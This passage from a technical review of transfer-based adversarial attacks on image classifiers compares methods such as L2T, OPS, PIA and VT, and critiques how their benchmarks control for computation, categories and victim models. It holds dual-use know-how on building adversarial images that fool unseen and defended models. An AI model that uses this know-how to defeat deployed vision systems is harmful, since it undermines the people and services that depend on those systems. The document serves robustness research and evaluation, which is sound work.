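None of the seven pairs is strictly orthogonal. The patch-wise attack and EMI each help alone, so a researcher who tested them separately would have recommended both, but using them together makes the attack weaker than using neither.

Settings matter as much as the choice of components. With I-FGSM, the dual example reaches 50.6% with a logarithmic schedule and 39.3% with an exponential one, although the exponential schedule is better by itself. Tuning can also remove most of the gain from adding a component. The logarithmic schedule adds 4.4 points to VT at the usual settings, but only 0.3 points (73.8% to 74.1%) when Zhang, Yao and Wang use the best settings for each version.

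Some apparent overlap comes from the scale, since success can't exceed 100%. If two components each raise an attack from 50% to 80%, their gains can't add up to 110%. It can be fairer to compare the share of failures each component removes. For VT, failures fall from 30.5% to 26.1% with the schedule and to 24.8% with the dual example. If each still removed the same share when the two were combined, 21.2% would remain, for a success rate of 78.8%. The measured 77.9% is 0.9 points below that, compared with 1.7 points below the sum of the separate gains, so about half of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. The losses for the patch-wise attack and EMI would still be losses on any scale.

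### Three or more components

Liang and colleagues ran a small version of the missing triplet test. They kept 20 copies per step, gave PIA half of them on average and divided the rest among the other transformations at random. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the results were:

| Transformations | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PIA | 82.9% |
| PIA and BSR | 83.4% |
| PIA and SIA | 83.6% |
| PIA, BSR and SIA | 84.4% |
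| PIA and SID | 85.5% |
| PIA, SID, BSR and SIA | 85.2% |

The triplet beats both pairs it contains, but the group of four is no better than PIA with SID. Trying the best pair first would have worked well here.

Applying transformations to separate copies avoids a problem that TA-Bench probably had, where up to six changes accumulated on the same image. In *The Ultimate Combo*, Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2023) call these arrangements parallel and serial. They found parallel combinations stronger and suggest that serial ones distort the image too much. They tested all 128 combinations of seven building blocks, including Admix, conversion to greyscale, and a block that joins DI, SI and TI. Adding a block nearly always helped or did no harm. The exceptions were sharpening and a filter that repaints the image in the style of a Picasso self-portrait. The best combination used every block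 except the Picasso filter.

SI and Admix weakened TA-Bench's winning attack, so their different result here supports the idea that they fail when too many changes accumulate. But adding blocks to a parallel combination also adds copies, so part of the benefit of a larger combination may come from averaging more gradients.

Adding a transformation can lower the success rate even when the transformations are combined in parallel. Adding CutMix, which pastes in a rectangle from another picture, to the block of DI, SI and TI cut average success from 81.8% to 54.0%. Adding greyscale instead raised it to 87.0%.

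### A genetic search over 48 augmentations

Yun and colleagues then searched a pool of 48 augmentations, counting DI, SI and TI together as one. Their algorithm imitates natural selection:

1. Create 20 random combinations, with each augmentation having a 55% chance of inclusion.
2. Build altered images with each combination and measure their success on the victim models.
3. Draw parents at random, favouring combinations with higher success.
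4. For 60% of the draws, cross two parents: keep what they share and toss a coin for the rest.
5. Switch each augmentation on or off with a 10% chance, then repeat from step 2.

They first tried this on the 128 combinations whose scores they already knew. Two generations were enough to reach more than 99% of the best success rate. Random drawing might have done nearly as well, since 40 different combinations drawn at random from the 128 would include one of the best six about 90% of the time.

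On the full pool, the same settings produced a combination of 33 augmentations that averaged 92.6% against ordinary models and 91.8% against adversarially trained ones. Among the existing attacks tested, the highest figures were 85.0% against ordinary models (TA-Bench's four transformations) and 82.5% against adversarially trained ones (VT with DI, SI and TI). The best of the 128 smaller combinations reached 89.6% and 85.3%, respectively.

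The search tried only a few dozen of 281 trillion possible combinations, so there is little reason to think that these 33 augmentations are special. A random starting combination contains about 26 augmentations on average, and the largest of 20 such combinations typically contains about 33. The selected combination may be strong mainly because it is large. Comparing it with other random sets of 33, at the same number of copies, would test this.

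The search also used information that a transfer attacker lacks. It ranked combinations by their success on the ImageNet victim models, which also appear in the final results. This tends to inflate the selected combination's score, though anyone can then reuse the combination without querying a victim.

### How L2T chooses transformations

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, search for transformations separately for each image, using only the surrogate. They noticed that the best transformation differed between images and between steps. In one example, shuffling worked best for a one-step attack, but the best two-step attack cropped the image and then darkened it.

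The number of possible sequences grows quickly. With five operations and one operation per step, the first step has 5 options, two steps have 25 and ten steps have

$$5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625.$$

Trying every sequence takes about 12 million gradient computations per image, even if sequences that begin the same way share their early computations. L2T's actual pool has 100 operations (ten kinds at ten strengths each), and L2T applies two in a row at every step. That allows $100^2=10{,}000$ ordered pairs per step and $10^{40}$ sequences over ten steps, before counting the choice of several copies.

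L2T therefore learns as it goes. It gives every operation a probability and repeats the following at each step:

1. Draw ten pairs of operations according to the current probabilities.
2. Apply each pair to its own copy of the image, compute the ten gradients and average them.
3. Update the momentum and the altered image as in MI.
4. Measure the surrogate's loss on the new image under the same ten pairs.
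5. Raise the probabilities of the operations that gave a high loss, then return to the first step.

L2T makes one small adjustment per step and never goes back to try another sequence, so Wang and colleagues overstate it when they describe it as learning the optimal combination at each step. The surrogate's loss is also an imperfect guide, since it can rise either because the attack survives a transformation or because the transformation ruins the picture. L2T's darkest setting, for example, divides pixel values by 1,024, which reduces a white pixel from 255 to about 0.25.

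With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, L2T had an average success rate of 90.0% over ten models, including the surrogate. BSR averaged 83.0%, SIA 82.3%, and AITL, which uses trained networks to choose transformations, 80.7%. Part of L2T's strength came from the number of transformed copies it used per step. Its average success rate on the nine other models rose from 75.7% with one copy to 91.1% with 20, then levelled off.

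### The random control for L2T

Zhu and colleagues also ran an appropriate control, replacing the learned choice with a random one. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, the random version scored 52.35%, compared with 90.0% for L2T. The smallest gap for any surrogate was 31 percentage points. They conclude that the attack has to choose its transformations carefully.

The size of the gap is puzzling, though. Plain MI, with no transformation, scored 54.3% in the same set-up, so random transformation apparently made it slightly worse. SIA also picks its operations at random, from a list of seven for each block of the image, and it reached 82.3%, so random choice can evidently work well with a suitable pool of operations.

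The learning rule makes the gap harder to explain. For a pair of operations $a$ and $b$, it changes the probability of $a$ by roughly

$$\Delta p_a=\rho\times\text{loss}\times p_b,$$

where the learning rate $\rho$ is 0.01. Suppose that all 100 operations start at 1% and the loss is 10. One pair then raises the probability of each of its operations from 1% to 1.1%. Ten steps of ten pairs draw each operation only about twice, so the probabilities would stay close to where they began. This is a rough calculation, since L2T starts from unequal random values, but it suggests that ten steps leave little time for learning.

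The gap may exist because the random version used fewer copies. Zhu and colleagues say only that it chooses a transformation at random in each iteration, and don't give the number of copies. But L2T reached 75.7% with a single copy, so a difference in copies can't explain the whole gap. The 38-point difference is weak evidence for the value of learning until someone reruns the control with the same pool, two operations per copy and the same number of copies.

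### Random operators and perturbations in OPS

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced OPS. OPS samples at random throughout and doesn't learn from one draw to the next, although Liang and colleagues group it with L2T as a search method.

At each step, OPS computes one gradient on the current image. It then draws several random noise patterns with a maximum size between half and three times the perturbation budget. With a budget of 16, the largest can change a pixel by 48. For each noisy image, OPS draws several operators, such as resizing, darkening or a common training augmentation. An operator may also be a chain of two, three or four of these, with each length equally represented. OPS averages all the gradients and finishes the step as in MI.

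With $T$ steps, $N_e$ perturbations and $N_p$ operators for each perturbation, the cost in gradient computations is

$$C=T\,(N_pN_e+1).$$

The default of ten steps, five perturbations and five operators requires 260 computations. Using 10 perturbations and 10 operators requires 1,010, and using 30 of each requires 9,010. With ResNet-18 as the source model, average success on seven other models was 81.1%, 88.1% and 91.3%, respectively. The first increase in computation, about fourfold, raised average success by 7 points, while the next, ninefold increase raised it by only 3.

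Guo and colleagues justify the method with a theory that a surrogate given a transformed image behaves like a slightly different model, so sampling transformations is a way of sampling nearby models. They measure the distance between two models by the difference in their average loss and infer that all accurate classifiers are close together. But two models that fail on completely different images can have the same average loss, which puts them at distance zero. The theory gives a reason for the averaging but is little help in predicting which operators will work against a given victim.

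They also point out that at low running times, DI and an improved version of it beat OPS. They explain that most operators in the pool are weaker than DI's resizing, and a small sample may not include resizing. This suggests comparing OPS at its default with a matched baseline of DI alone, using 26 copies per step. Guo and colleagues kept every rival's original settings, so their results don't include this comparison.

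### A new transformation inside L2T and OPS

Liang and colleagues added PIA to the pools of L2T and OPS without changing anything else. The averages below cover eight models, including the surrogate:

| Attack | ResNet-50: without → with PIA | DenseNet-121: without → with PIA |
|---|---|---|
| MI | 49.5% → 63.2% | 52.2% → 64.8% |
| L2T | 90.9% → 92.1% | 90.5% → 91.5% |
| OPS | 93.2% → 94.2% | 92.9% → 93.7% |

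PIA adds about 13 points to MI and about one to the others. The ceiling doesn't fully explain this difference. From DenseNet-121, PIA removes about a quarter of MI's failures but only a tenth of L2T's, probably because L2T's pool already includes much of what PIA does. The smaller gains still appear in all four tests, and PIA adds almost no running time.

These results show that PIA is a useful addition, but not that perspective changes are better than other additions, since Liang and colleagues added no other new transformation to L2T or OPS. SID would be the natural comparison, because it nearly ties with PIA when each is used alone.

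### A fair rival for a searched attack

A searched attack usually differs from a fixed one in three ways. It computes more gradients, it draws on more transformations and it has a rule for choosing among them. Suppose that the fixed attack normally costs $c$ and the searched attack costs $C$. The difference in success can be split accordingly:

$$\begin{aligned}S(\text{search},C)-S(\text{fixed},c)={}&\big[S(\text{fixed},C)-S(\text{fixed},c)\big]\\&+\big[S(\text{random},C)-S(\text{fixed},C)\big]\\&+\big[S(\text{search},C)-S(\text{random},C)\big]\end{aligned}$$

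The first bracket is the effect of extra computation, and the second is the effect of the larger pool. Only the third measures the effect of the search, and only if the random version uses the same pool and the same amount of computation. $C$ should also include the time spent on choosing, because L2T, for example, runs the surrogate again to update its probabilities.

The usual comparison doesn't separate these effects. In Liang and colleagues' tests, L2T uses up to 225 copies per step, more than ten times as many as PIA. An attacker could use the additional computation to run PIA with more copies, but there is no result for that.

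The studies differ in how much of this they control:

| Study | Control for the choice of transformations | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues (L2T) | Random choice in place of learning | Whether the number of copies was equal |
| Guo and colleagues (OPS) | None needed for learning, since OPS chooses at random | Whether one good transformation would do as well at equal cost |
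| Yun and colleagues | Genetic search checked against all 128 small combinations | Whether random sets of the same size would match the 33 |
| Liang and colleagues (PIA mixtures) | Random mixtures of other transformations, always with 20 copies | Whether the ranking holds with more copies |

Guo and colleagues' results offer an indirect test of L2T. On the same seven victim models, with ResNet-18 as the source, L2T averaged 79.0%, while the default OPS, which involves no learning, averaged 81.1% with 26 gradient computations per step. This shows that random choice is a much stronger alternative to learning than the 52.35% in Zhu and colleagues' control suggests. It doesn't prove that learning is useless, because OPS also has a different pool and adds noise.

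Two more runs would separate the effect of the transformation pool from the effect of learning. One would choose randomly from L2T's pool, and the other would apply L2T's learning rule to OPS's pool, both with the same number of copies as the original attacks. If learning improves results with both pools, the gain can be attributed to learning. If the same pool gives better results whether the choice is random or learned, researchers would do better to look for good transformations than for better ways to choose among them.

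## A 2026 retest of more than a hundred attacks

For their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues ran 105 untargeted and 14 targeted attacks with TransferAttack, their public collection of attack code. All earlier retests were much smaller. They ranked the attacks separately within six categories and did not test combinations across categories. Pairing every untargeted attack with each attack from another category would have required up to 4,402 more tests.

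The retest used 1,000 images, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6, or 300 steps for targeted attacks. The surrogate was ResNet-50 for most attacks. The resulting images were tested on eight standard models (ResNet-50 itself, three other convolutional networks and four transformers) and five defences. Three defences clean the image before classifying it, one is an adversarially trained model and one is randomised smoothing. Attacks that change only the input, the loss or the surrogate were run on top of MI unless they came with their own update rule.

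| Category | What the attacks change | Highest average success | An older attack in the same category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | The rule that turns gradients into steps | MEF (2025), 77.5% | VT with momentum (2021), 52.7% |
| Input transformation | The image before each gradient computation | OPS (2025), 91.2% | DEM (2020), 68.1% |
| Advanced objective | The loss | BFA (2024), 71.6% | NAA (2022), 40.5% |
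| Model-related | The surrogate, or how gradients pass through it | DRA (2022), 86.4% | SGM (2020), 46.5% |
| Ensemble-based | The number of surrogates | MoreBayesian (2023), 74.1% | Plain ensemble (2017), 66.8% |
| Generation-based | The loop, which a trained network replaces | LTP (2021), 75.1% | CDTP (2019), 69.6% |

Several of the review's authors had a stake in the result. Xiaosen Wang, the first author, co-invented VT, Admix, PGN, SIA and BSR, among other attacks. But other researchers invented all six category winners, so the ranking doesn't appear to favor the reviewers' own attacks.

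OPS, which averages gradients over randomly chosen transformations and noise, has the highest average of any attack in the review. On the eight standard models it averaged 96.9%, almost 10 points more than L2T, which learns its transformations during the attack. The size of this lead is hard to interpret because both attacks can be run with more or less compute, and the review gives their settings only in its code.

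### Where newer attacks did worse

Newer attacks were not always stronger. The two oldest generation-based attacks ranked first and second in their category, and none of the five newer ones exceeded 58.5%. But some of the newer attacks had other aims. DiffAttack, for example, is designed to make the alteration hard to see.

The ensemble results are worse for recent work. A plain ensemble, which averages its models' outputs, scored 66.8%. Of four later methods that reweight the models or adjust their gradients, only AdaEA scored higher, at 67.1%. SVRE scored 66.2%, SMER 65.3% and CWA 59.7%. With the four surrogates left out of the average, AdaEA still leads by less than half a point and the other three still trail. Wang and colleagues conclude that all four methods outperform the plain ensemble, but their own figures don't support this.

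Something similar happened with targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues write that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones, but the four purpose-built attacks averaged 20.7%, compared with 31.9% for the five others. The best purpose-built attack, Everywhere, averaged 41.3%, while L2T, built for untargeted attacks, reached 56.6%.

The review lists 21 gradient-based attacks that came after VT, and ten of them scored lower than VT. Wang and colleagues name two, AI-FGTM (2022) and AdaMSI-FGM (2024), as signs that papers in this field make unfair comparisons. AI-FGTM borrows its step sizes and momentum from Adam, a common method for training networks. AdaMSI-FGM adapts its momentum and step size as it goes and drops the sign operation.

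But the retest doesn't give every attack the same amount of computation. Each attack runs for ten steps but otherwise keeps its own settings, including its number of copies. The table adds the amount of computation each attack usually needs and a second average, calculated from the published scores, that leaves out ResNet-50.

| Attack | Gradient computations per step | Average over all 13 models | Average without the surrogate |
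|---|---|---|---|
| MI (2018) | 1 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| AI-FGTM (2022) | 1 | 36.3% | 31.0% |
| AdaMSI-FGM (2024) | 1 | 39.9% | 34.9% |
| VT with momentum (2021) | 21 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| PGN (2023) | 40 | 70.6% | 68.2% |

VT used 21 times as many gradient computations as the two attacks it beat, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM. MI is a fairer comparison because it uses the same number as they do. AI-FGTM's success rate is 2 points lower than MI's, and AdaMSI-FGM's is less than 2 points higher. The suspicion about weak baselines may well be right, but the comparison with MI is better evidence for it than the comparison with VT. A still better test would give both update rules 20 noisy copies and then compare them with VT. AI-FGTM was also meant to make the alteration less visible, which success rates don't measure.

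The base attack affects the score as much as the amount of computation does. In the review, Staircase, which refines the sign step, scored 31.4%, while the gradient rescaling attack by Han and colleagues, which serves much the same purpose, scored 53.9%. The review added Staircase to plain I-FGSM but ran rescaling with momentum and an average over noisy points. Those extras probably account for most of the 22.5-point gap, since the two methods performed about equally when Han and colleagues tested both in the same strong attack in 2023. Staircase scored 3.7 points higher than I-FGSM alone.

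### One copy of DI, or several

The transformation results partly correct for differences in the number of image copies each method uses. DI, which resizes and pads the image, scored 49.6% with its usual single copy. DEM averages the gradient over several copies, each with a different range of sizes, and scored 68.1%. Admix, a year newer than DEM, scored 56.6%.

Of the 15 transformation attacks after DEM, six scored clearly higher, six clearly lower, and three within a point of it. Wang and colleagues again blame this on missing baselines. Their result fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that DI beats VT and Admix when all three use the same number of copies.

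A third set of results points the same way. Wang, Gao and Xu (2026), in *Season*, propose an add-on that separates the coarse and fine patterns in each gradient. They tested it on eight older attacks, which they ran under Zhao and colleagues' settings, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and eight other models as victims. Without the add-on, the order of DI, VT and Admix is the exact reverse of the one in the review:

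| Attack | Review, all 13 models | Review, seven standard victims | Season paper, eight standard victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admix | 56.6% | 61.1% | 73.2% |
| VT | 52.7% | 54.6% | 74.5% |
| DI | 49.6% | 50.9% | 82.9% |

The order stays the same in the middle column, which leaves out the surrogate and the five defences, so neither explains the reversal. The most likely explanation is the number of copies, which was enough to reverse the order of VT and DI in Zhao and colleagues' own tests. Another difference is that Wang, Gao and Xu required only the surrogate to classify the images correctly, so the victims' ordinary mistakes count as successes and raise all three scores.

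### What goes into the average

Including the surrogate, ResNet-50, adds about 5 points to MI's average and less than 1 to that of OPS. When all the attacks in a group fool ResNet-50 nearly every time, this narrows the gaps between them without changing their order. It can change the order in the model-related category, because some of those attacks train their own surrogate. For them ResNet-50 is another victim model, while the other attacks score almost 100% on it because they use it as their surrogate.

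IAA, which smooths the surrogate's activation functions, fooled ResNet-50 every time and had an average success rate of 48.1%. MTA, which trains a new surrogate, fooled ResNet-50 68.7% of the time and averaged 47.0%. On the 12 models that neither attack used as its surrogate, MTA led by 45.2% to 43.7%. The same category also includes both attacks that start from ResNet-50 and ten that start from a vision transformer, so comparing these two groups partly means comparing their surrogates.

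The adversarially trained model probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the images without any attack. I-FGSM scored 39.7% on it, MI 40.6% and VT 41.9%, while the same three attacks ranged from 17.7% to 57.3% on Inception-v3. An attack that barely transfers to other models is unlikely to fool a hardened one 40% of the time. In Zhao and colleagues' test, almost all of PGD's apparent success on a hardened model came from errors the model made without any attack.

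The targeted results fit this reading. Apart from OPS, no targeted attack in the review scored above 0.3% on the same model. Ordinary mistakes would inflate an untargeted score, but they would almost never produce the label the attacker had picked. The low targeted scores are not proof, since targeted attacks also fail against hardened models for other reasons. The model's error rate on unaltered images would settle the question, but Wang and colleagues do not report it.

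OPS is the exception, with a targeted success rate of 45.2% on the adversarially trained model but only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16. Its scores on the other four defences are also far above its scores on most standard models. These five defence scores may count any misclassification, not just images classified as the chosen label. If so, its targeted average of 37.7% is too high.

Suppose that the model's error on unaltered images is $c$ and that the attack leaves those images misclassified. The share of the remaining images that an attack with success rate $s$ really turns is then

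$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

The lowest score of any untargeted attack on this model is 38.4%, so $c$ can hardly be much higher than that. With $c=38\%$, I-FGSM falls from 39.7% to 2.7%, VT from 41.9% to 6.3%, MEF from 47.6% to 15.5%, OPS from 60.9% to 36.9% and DRA from 70.8% to 52.9%. On this calculation, MEF turns more than twice as many images as VT, although its raw score is less than 6 points higher.

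Errors at that level would also add about 3 points to every attack's 13-model average. They wouldn't change the ranking, but they would make weak attacks look stronger than they are. Randomised smoothing may have the same problem on a smaller scale, because I-FGSM scored 26.2% on it and VT 30.5%.

Small gaps in these tables deserve little weight. Foolmix, RAP and VT averaged 53.1%, 53.6% and 52.7%, but Wang and colleagues published only one score for each attack and victim, with no estimate of how much it would vary between runs. The 1,000 images are enough to distinguish MEF from VT, but not to rank Foolmix, RAP and VT.

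### Variance tuning under three headings

Ranking attacks within categories makes the choice of category part of the result. Researchers don't agree on where VT belongs:

- Wang and colleagues call it a gradient-based attack, alongside MI and NI, because it corrects the gradient before the momentum step.
- Zhao and colleagues count it as an input transformation, alongside DI and Admix, because it adds noise to the image.
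- Li and colleagues put it under "gradient computation", alongside IR and TAIG and attacks on a model's internal features.

All three descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different verdicts. As a gradient rule, VT was a clear advance in 2021, since in the 2026 retest it beats the best earlier attack of that kind, the patch-wise attack at 44.7%, by 8 points. As an input transformation, it was already out of date when it appeared, since DEM from 2020 beats it by more than 15 points. Both comparisons used the same set-up, apart from the number of copies. Li and colleagues' heading led to a third verdict because they compared VT with a matched baseline, which beat it, instead of with similar attacks.

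Wang, Gao and Xu avoid the choice by listing VT twice, as VMI-FGSM among the gradient rules and as VT among the input transformations, citing the same 2021 paper for both. They also describe PI-FGSM as the patch-wise attack in one part of their paper and as a look-ahead rule in another, treating two attacks with the same abbreviation as one.

Researchers also disagree on how to classify attacks other than VT. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the field into five categories that differ from all of those above. It groups MIG, which accumulates momentum from integrated gradients, with FIA and NAA as attacks on features that models share. Wang and colleagues count MIG as gradient-based but place TAIG, the other well-known attack built on integrated gradients, under advanced objectives. Jin and colleagues list one attack, GE-AdvGAN, in two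 of their categories.

A new attack can also look better when it is categorized separately from a similar, stronger one. Foolmix (2024) blends the image with random blocks of pixels before computing gradients, much as Admix does with pictures from other classes. The review lists Foolmix as gradient-based, and in that category its 53.1% looks about as good as VT. Admix is three years older and scores higher, at 56.6%.

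MoreBayesian draws slightly different weights for the surrogate at each step. Whether it ranks first depends on how it is categorized. Li and colleagues treat it as a way of training surrogates and compare it with methods including DRA. Wang and colleagues treat it as an ensemble, and it ranks first in that category by 7 points. In their model-related category, its 74.1% would have put it fourth, 12 points behind DRA.

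### Comparing within a category or on a combined base

Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks mainly within their own category. They argue that ranking attacks from different categories against each other may mislead, because they can be used together. An attacker can combine a new momentum rule with a new transformation, for example. They also object to papers that test a new transformation against gradient rules, because transformations usually score higher and the new attack wins easily.

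One run per attack is enough to compare a hundred attacks. Using MI as the common base shows the effect of each transformation with little interference from others. The approach also works as a first check for overlooked rivals, and DEM's strong result came from this kind of comparison.

Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also test a new method on a strong combined base, such as their mixture of noise, dropped patches, resizing, shifting and momentum. On TA-Bench, NAA lost its lead with that base, and SE performed strongly, which tests with plain I-FGSM had not shown.

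DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate, leads the model-related attacks by more than 10 points in the 2026 retest, where it is used on top of MI alone. On TA-Bench it also did very well with a plain base, but on the combined base it did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. Someone who picked DRA from the 2026 ranking and then added four transformations could therefore end up with a weaker attack than if they had left the surrogate unchanged. However, TA-Bench's figures are for a budget of 8, and RFA, another retrained surrogate, was harmful on the combined base at 8 but useful at 16. DRA would need to be tested at 16 to see whether it also does better there.

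The gain from Season, a more recent add-on, also depends on the base attack. Season raised average success across eight attacks by 6.6 points, but the gains ranged from 1.0 point for DI, the strongest of the eight, to 15.5 for TI and 16.0 for SI. In a further test with five surrogates and two budgets, it changed DI's score by between −0.6 and +1.3 points. An attacker who already uses DI with several copies would gain very little from Season, despite the 6.6-point average.

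The combined base has its own weaknesses. A method tested on it can fail because the base already has the same effect, or because one more change distorts the image too much, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. Results can also depend heavily on the surrogate, as LinBP's did. Any fixed base also soon becomes outdated. DI and TI, two of the four transformations in Li and colleagues' mixture, date from 2019, and the 2026 retest ranks several newer transformations far above both.

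The two recommendations overlap, since Wang and colleagues also suggest studying how attacks from different categories work together, though they leave that to others. A within-category test shows whether a new component does its job better than the alternatives, and a test on a combined base shows whether it helps someone who already has those alternatives. The within-category test depends on how attacks are categorized, and the headings differ so much that it would be safer to choose rivals by what they do to the image or the gradient. For VT, the rivals would be any attacks that average over altered copies, whatever they are called.

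A weak baseline makes either test uninformative. Jin and colleagues use plain I-FGSM as their baseline and take a higher score as a sign of a better attack. In the 2026 retest, all 26 other gradient-based attacks score higher than I-FGSM, including the older, single-step FGSM.

### Model weights, saved images and stated cost

Wang and colleagues end with advice for any comparison, starting with which model weights to use. Torchvision, a widely used library of ready-trained image models, has released new weights for its ResNet family that were trained on more heavily altered images and are more robust. Two papers can therefore both report using ResNet-50 even though one paper's model is easier to fool than the other's. Wang and colleagues recommend the new weights, which the library loads under the setting "DEFAULT".

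They don't measure how much the weights change the scores, but scores differ enough between papers to matter. MI images from ResNet-50 fooled MobileNet-v2 53.4% of the time in the review and 76.7% of the time in the tests by Wang, Gao and Xu, with the same budget and number of steps. The weights may explain part of the gap, along with the choice of images and a slightly larger step size. Readers can't separate these causes unless each paper states exactly which weights it used. "DEFAULT" is not exact enough, because a later release of the library can assign it to other weights.

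Adopting new weights also makes old scores unusable as a reference, so researchers who switch have to rerun the older attacks instead of copying numbers from earlier tables. This is more work, but it removes the temptation to compare scores from different set-ups.

Second, Wang and colleagues recommend saving altered images in a standard format such as PNG or JPG before testing them. Pixel values are fractions during an attack, and several studies pass them to the victim model without rounding. A real attacker usually has to send an image file, in which every value is a whole number from 0 to 255.

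With the usual schedule of ten steps of 1.6, rounding should make little difference. A pixel that moved at every step ends up 0, 3.2, 6.4, 9.6, 12.8 or 16 away from its original value, unless it hit the limits of 0 or 255. If the original value was a whole number, rounding shifts the result by at most 0.4, a fortieth of the budget of 16. Software that cuts off the decimals instead can shift it by up to 0.8. The same error matters more in attacks with smaller budgets, because it is a larger share of the change.

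PNG keeps the rounded pixel values exactly, but JPG discards fine detail, which can remove part of the alteration and push some pixels past the budget. JPG compression makes the test harder and often more realistic, but the results should not appear in the same table as results from PNG files.

Finally, Wang and colleagues ask future papers to report and analyse how much computation attacks use, since many recent attacks owe part of their strength to extra copies. Their own tables don't include this information. Listing the number of steps, copies per step and gradient computations per copy beside each score would be enough for a reader to judge how much computation VT used to gain its 14-point lead over MI, and how much OPS used to reach first place.

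## Changing the models and defences under attack

Wang and He, Han and colleagues, and Ge and colleagues mostly tested their attacks by crafting them on one convolutional network and trying them on another. These networks process images in similar ways, so an attack can work well on all of them and still fail on a model with a different design.

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, checked this by running 12 attacks against 18 victims of four kinds:

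- four convolutional networks
- seven vision transformers
- four spiking networks, whose units send a pulse only when their accumulated input passes a threshold
- three dynamic networks, which first classify a shrunken image and look at smaller regions in full detail only if they are unsure.

Seven of the convolutional networks and transformers also served as surrogates. The test used 5,000 ImageNet images that all seven classified correctly, and a perturbation budget of 16. These are some of the success rates with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

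| Attack | DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | ViT-B (transformer) | Spiking ResNet-34 | Dynamic DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49.0% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 7.3% |
| TI | 41.2% | 3.6% | 68.7% | 26.6% |
| MI | 67.1% | 6.2% | 76.0% | 16.8% |
| IR | 77.2% | 7.8% | 63.2% | 13.4% |
| SGM | 84.6% | 13.4% | 63.9% | 17.6% |
| LinBP | 92.9% | 9.5% | 79.3% | 18.0% |

LinBP is the strongest attack on DenseNet-121, but SGM beats it on all seven transformers. TI is the weakest attack on DenseNet-121 and the strongest on the dynamic network. IR beats MI on the first two victims and loses to it on the last two. Each of these attacks could look better or worse than a rival depending on which victim's results a paper reported.

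The ranking of attacks can depend even on a setting in the victim model. A dynamic network stops processing an image once its confidence passes a threshold, and most attacks did better when that threshold was higher. Yu and colleagues used the threshold at which most attacks other than TI transferred worst, which partly explains why TI ranked first.

Two of their results need caution. The first is the high success on spiking networks, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the sensitivity of the spiking units. The surrogates had to classify the original images correctly, but the spiking and dynamic networks did not, so ordinary mistakes by those victims count as successes and may explain part of this result. The second is that MI beat VT with momentum on 16 of the 17 victims other than the surrogate. In the 2026 retest by Wang and colleagues, with the same surrogate and budget, VT led MI by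 14 points. The newer kinds of victim can't explain this disagreement, because MI also won on the ordinary convolutional networks. A difference in settings is more likely.

### Three scores for eighteen victims

Yu and colleagues propose three ways to score an attack on all 18 victims. The first averages the outputs of the 18 models and treats the result as a single victim. The second counts how many of the models an image fools, and the third is the share of images that fool every one of them. If $z_{nh}$ is 1 when image $n$ fools victim $h$ and 0 otherwise, the second and third scores are

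$$P_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{h}z_{nh},\qquad P_3=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\prod_{h}z_{nh}$$

| Surrogate and attack | Success on the averaged model | Victims fooled, out of 18 | Images that fool all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, PGD | 2.7% | 4.2 | 0.10% |
| ResNet-50, LinBP | 13.4% | 8.3 | 0.52% |
| ResNet-50, SGM | 21.6% | 7.7 | 1.22% |
| ViT-B, PGD | 7.2% | 5.1 | 0.40% |
| ViT-B, DI | 36.6% | 9.4 | 5.56% |

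Whether LinBP or SGM ranks higher depends on the score. LinBP fools more models per image because it does so well on convolutional and spiking networks, but SGM does better on the other two scores. The second score is the usual average success rate, with the surrogate included, multiplied by 18, so it also depends on how many victims of each kind are in the list.

The third score is very strict because an image counts only if it fools every victim. SGM fooled the largest transformer, ViT-L, with only 4.8% of its images, so its third score could not have been higher than 4.8%. Adding a victim can lower the score but never raise it. A real attacker usually has a particular victim in mind and does not need one image that fools them all.

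Yu and colleagues conclude from these low scores that earlier work had overestimated transfer. This was a fair criticism of papers that tested only convolutional networks, but it applies to the attacks of 2023. In the 2026 retest, OPS examples made on ResNet-50 had an average success rate of 96.9% against eight undefended models, half of them transformers.

### The same attack from two surrogates

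TA-Bench, whose grid search supplied the strong base attack, also shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. Li and colleagues added SGM to that base and ran the combined attack with either ResNet-50 or ViT-B as the surrogate, at a budget of 8. The table gives the victim models' average accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The three middle rows are averages calculated from the published scores.

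| Victims | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models other than the surrogate | 31.97% | 28.80% |
| The eight models that both surrogates attacked | 29.9% | 28.6% |
| VGG-19 and Inception-v3 only | 5.3% | 32.4% |
| DeiT-B, BEiT-B and Swin-B only | 44.0% | 22.5% |
| The most resistant victim | 48.32% | 37.24% |

ViT-B's lead of 3.2 points in the first row is partly due to the two surrogates attacking different victims. A surrogate never attacks itself, so ResNet-50 had to attack ViT-B, a difficult victim, while ViT-B did not. On the eight victims they share, the lead falls to 1.3 points. Choosing other sets of victims can change the result far more. A paper that used only VGG-19 and Inception-v3 would have found ResNet-50 better by 27 points, and one that used only the three transformers would have found it worse by more than 21.

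Li and colleagues recommend transformers as surrogates in general. The last row of the table supports this best, because an attacker who knows nothing about the victim has reason to care about the worst case.

The surrogate can also change which method wins. With plain I-FGSM as the base, FIA beat NAA when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or VGG-19, but NAA won with each of the other eight surrogates. When Li and colleagues repeated their tests on 15 additional victim models, most conclusions held, but the strongest attack changed from SE with DeiT-B as the surrogate to LinBP with ConvNeXt-B.

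### Resizing and cropping by the victim

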